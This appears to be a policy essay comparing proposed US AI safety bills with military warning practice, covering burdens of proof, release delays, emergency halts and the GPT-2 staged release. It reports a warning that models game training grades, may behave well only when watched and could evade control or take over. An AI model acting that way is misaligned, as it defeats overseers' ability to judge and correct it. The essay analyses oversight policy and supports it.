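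The SAFE AI Act combines two burdens of proof. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the bill's Republican backer, wants companies "to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Jacobs describes the emergency power to stop a model as a response to a "serious and immediate danger", which the government would presumably have to show. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

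Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The emergency power would start almost at once, while most other measures would not start for 18 months. If models keep improving at about twice the old pace, as METR found at Anthropic, they would progress roughly as much in those 18 months as they used to in three years.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which sets a much higher threshold for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Anthropic calls these sensible policies. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its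 ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft may make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty in setting thresholds. Grabo distinguished how likely an attack was from how soon it would come. Similarly, a model could be very likely to help someone build a weapon next year without posing an imminent risk today. If a law requires imminence, officials have to wait for tactical warning before they act. That is too late if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies.

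None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is narrower and would only collect evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Like extra reconnaissance, this monitoring could be worthwhile even if the probability of danger is far too low to justify a halt.

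### Where the comparison with military warning fails

Military analysts can count past wars, but there has been no AI catastrophe of the kind these bills are meant to prevent, so people start from very different probabilities. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. Neither group has a strong claim to be believed, since AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an average chance of 8.6% and the forecasters 2.3%.

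The lack of a base rate matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose one official initially puts the probability of a danger at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, which raises their estimates to about 1% and 53%. Both should support a measure with a threshold of 0.4%, but they will disagree about one with a threshold of 20%. Governments can therefore agree on measures with low thresholds without agreeing on the initial probability.

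An invasion also has an expected date, or at least a season, after which the army has either crossed the border or gone home and officials can stand down. An AI danger may build up over many releases and remain after each of them, so an uneventful month proves little and a delay may only postpone the harm. A warning without a date can't be proved wrong, because the person who gave it can always say the danger is still coming. A useful AI warning should specify a period and the observable steps that should appear if it is right.

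The firms being judged also hold the evidence. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complains that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do. The groups want binding rules, so they have a reason to stress the point, but outsiders do depend on companies for data on unreleased models.

AI regulators can get evidence more easily than military analysts can, because a government can order a domestic company to hand over its test records but cannot order an enemy to open its barracks. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of producing evidence on the developer, and to delay a release if the developer refuses. But a refusal is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, since the developer may be protecting trade secrets. Treating it as proof would repeat the mistake that American analysts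 made about Iraq in 2002.

### A warning without proof

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

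This statement has most of the parts of a strategic warning. It describes an event, a period and a way the event could come about, and offers no proof. The word "high" is a familiar weakness, because it could mean 10% or 50%. Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in a 2023 post, without giving a calendar date.

The vagueness of Christiano's estimate matters less than it seems to. A takeover would presumably do much more than $1 trillion of harm, but even at that figure, a 10% risk justifies a $2 billion delay if the delay averts at least 2% of the expected loss. If the risk is 50%, the delay needs to avert only 0.4%. An official who accepts even the 10% reading should therefore spend more time looking for a delay that would reduce the risk than asking Christiano for a precise number.

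An official may also reject both readings. Christiano is one expert, and many others think a takeover in that period is very unlikely. Following Grabo's advice about odd reports, the official should still keep the warning on file and look for the indications it implies, such as models that cheat more often as their training continues, or that behave well only when they think someone is watching. If those signs became rarer under careful testing, the warning would lose force well before November 2029.

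### GPT-2 as an alleged false alarm

People who distrust such warnings often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers mocked this caution as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 soon looked primitive compared with newer models.

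OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 could be misused was a false alarm by the definition used for military alerts, because no serious harm followed. The lack of misuse before November proves little, since most people couldn't get the full model until then. But nothing dramatic happened after its release either, which suggests that GPT-2 itself was never very dangerous.

OpenAI's threshold for delaying the full release of GPT-2 may still have been reasonable. It was open about its uncertainty and described the staged release as an experiment. The main burden fell on researchers, who had to wait nine months for the largest version, and OpenAI used the time to have outside groups study possible misuse. The decision was also easy to reverse. But the last part of the delay could have prevented very little, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019.

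Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 made people less willing to believe later warnings. The mixed evidence on the cry-wolf effect suggests it may have done so for some. OpenAI might have limited any such effect by saying more clearly how likely it thought serious misuse was. If it had said 5%, for example, people would have expected an uneventful release.

### A graded scheme

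The scheme in this table is an inference from the arguments above, and no government has proposed it in this form. The periods are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence that triggers it | Who decides | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A training run above a set size, or a serious incident | Nobody has to, because the law requires it | It doesn't, but Congress reviews it every two years |
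| Outside testing | The developer can't rule out a listed danger, or its pace of progress jumps | A technical agency such as CAISI | When the agency publishes its findings |
| Delay of a release | Outside tests leave the danger open, or the developer withholds data | The regulator | After 60 days, with one renewal unless new evidence appears |
| Halt to training or use | Strong evidence that a catastrophe is a substantial possibility and that safeguards are failing | The Commerce Secretary, with a court review within 14 days | After 30 days, unless the government makes its case again |

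As on the military ladder, the higher steps need stronger evidence. In an invented example, a delay costs $2 billion and averts 10% of a $1 trillion loss from a catastrophe, while a halt costs a further $60 billion and averts another 30%. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, but the halt is better than the delay only if that chance is above 20%. At 5%, the delay has an expected net gain of $3 billion and the halt an expected net loss of $42 billion.

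The developer should carry the burden of proof for a short delay, because it holds the evidence and a mistake would do limited harm. The government should carry the burden for a halt, but the standard should be a substantial probability, such as one in five, rather than proof. The technical agency should publish its estimate of that probability, and the Secretary, who answers to the public for the consequences, should decide how to respond.

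The 60 days should begin only when the developer has given the testers what they need. Otherwise a company could stall until the time ran out, as drug makers could before 1962. When a delay expires, the regulator must find new evidence, meet the higher standard for a halt, or let the release go ahead. The delay limit should be longer for publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. An emergency halt should be able to start before the court has ruled, because 14 days is too long to wait when a model is already escaping control.

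The main objection is that every powerful model might reach the third step. Tests can rarely rule out a danger, so developers would have to wait 60 or 120 days before each release, and the scheme would in effect become a licensing system. Large companies could cope with the delays better than small ones, and foreign developers could ignore the scheme. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the probabilities separating the steps are guesses.

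Expiry dates only partly answer this objection. If delays became automatic, people could no longer use them to tell which models were unusually dangerous, as happened with the American terrorism alert scale, which never fell below yellow. The regulator could publish how often delayed models turned out to have a real problem, and narrow the list of dangers if hardly any did. Foreign rivals are a harder problem because they reduce the share of the loss that a delay averts, and a national regulator can do little about that alone. If that share fell to 1%, the threshold for a $2 billion delay would be 20%. The regulator should then rely mainly on reporting, testing and safeguards that work whatever other countries do.
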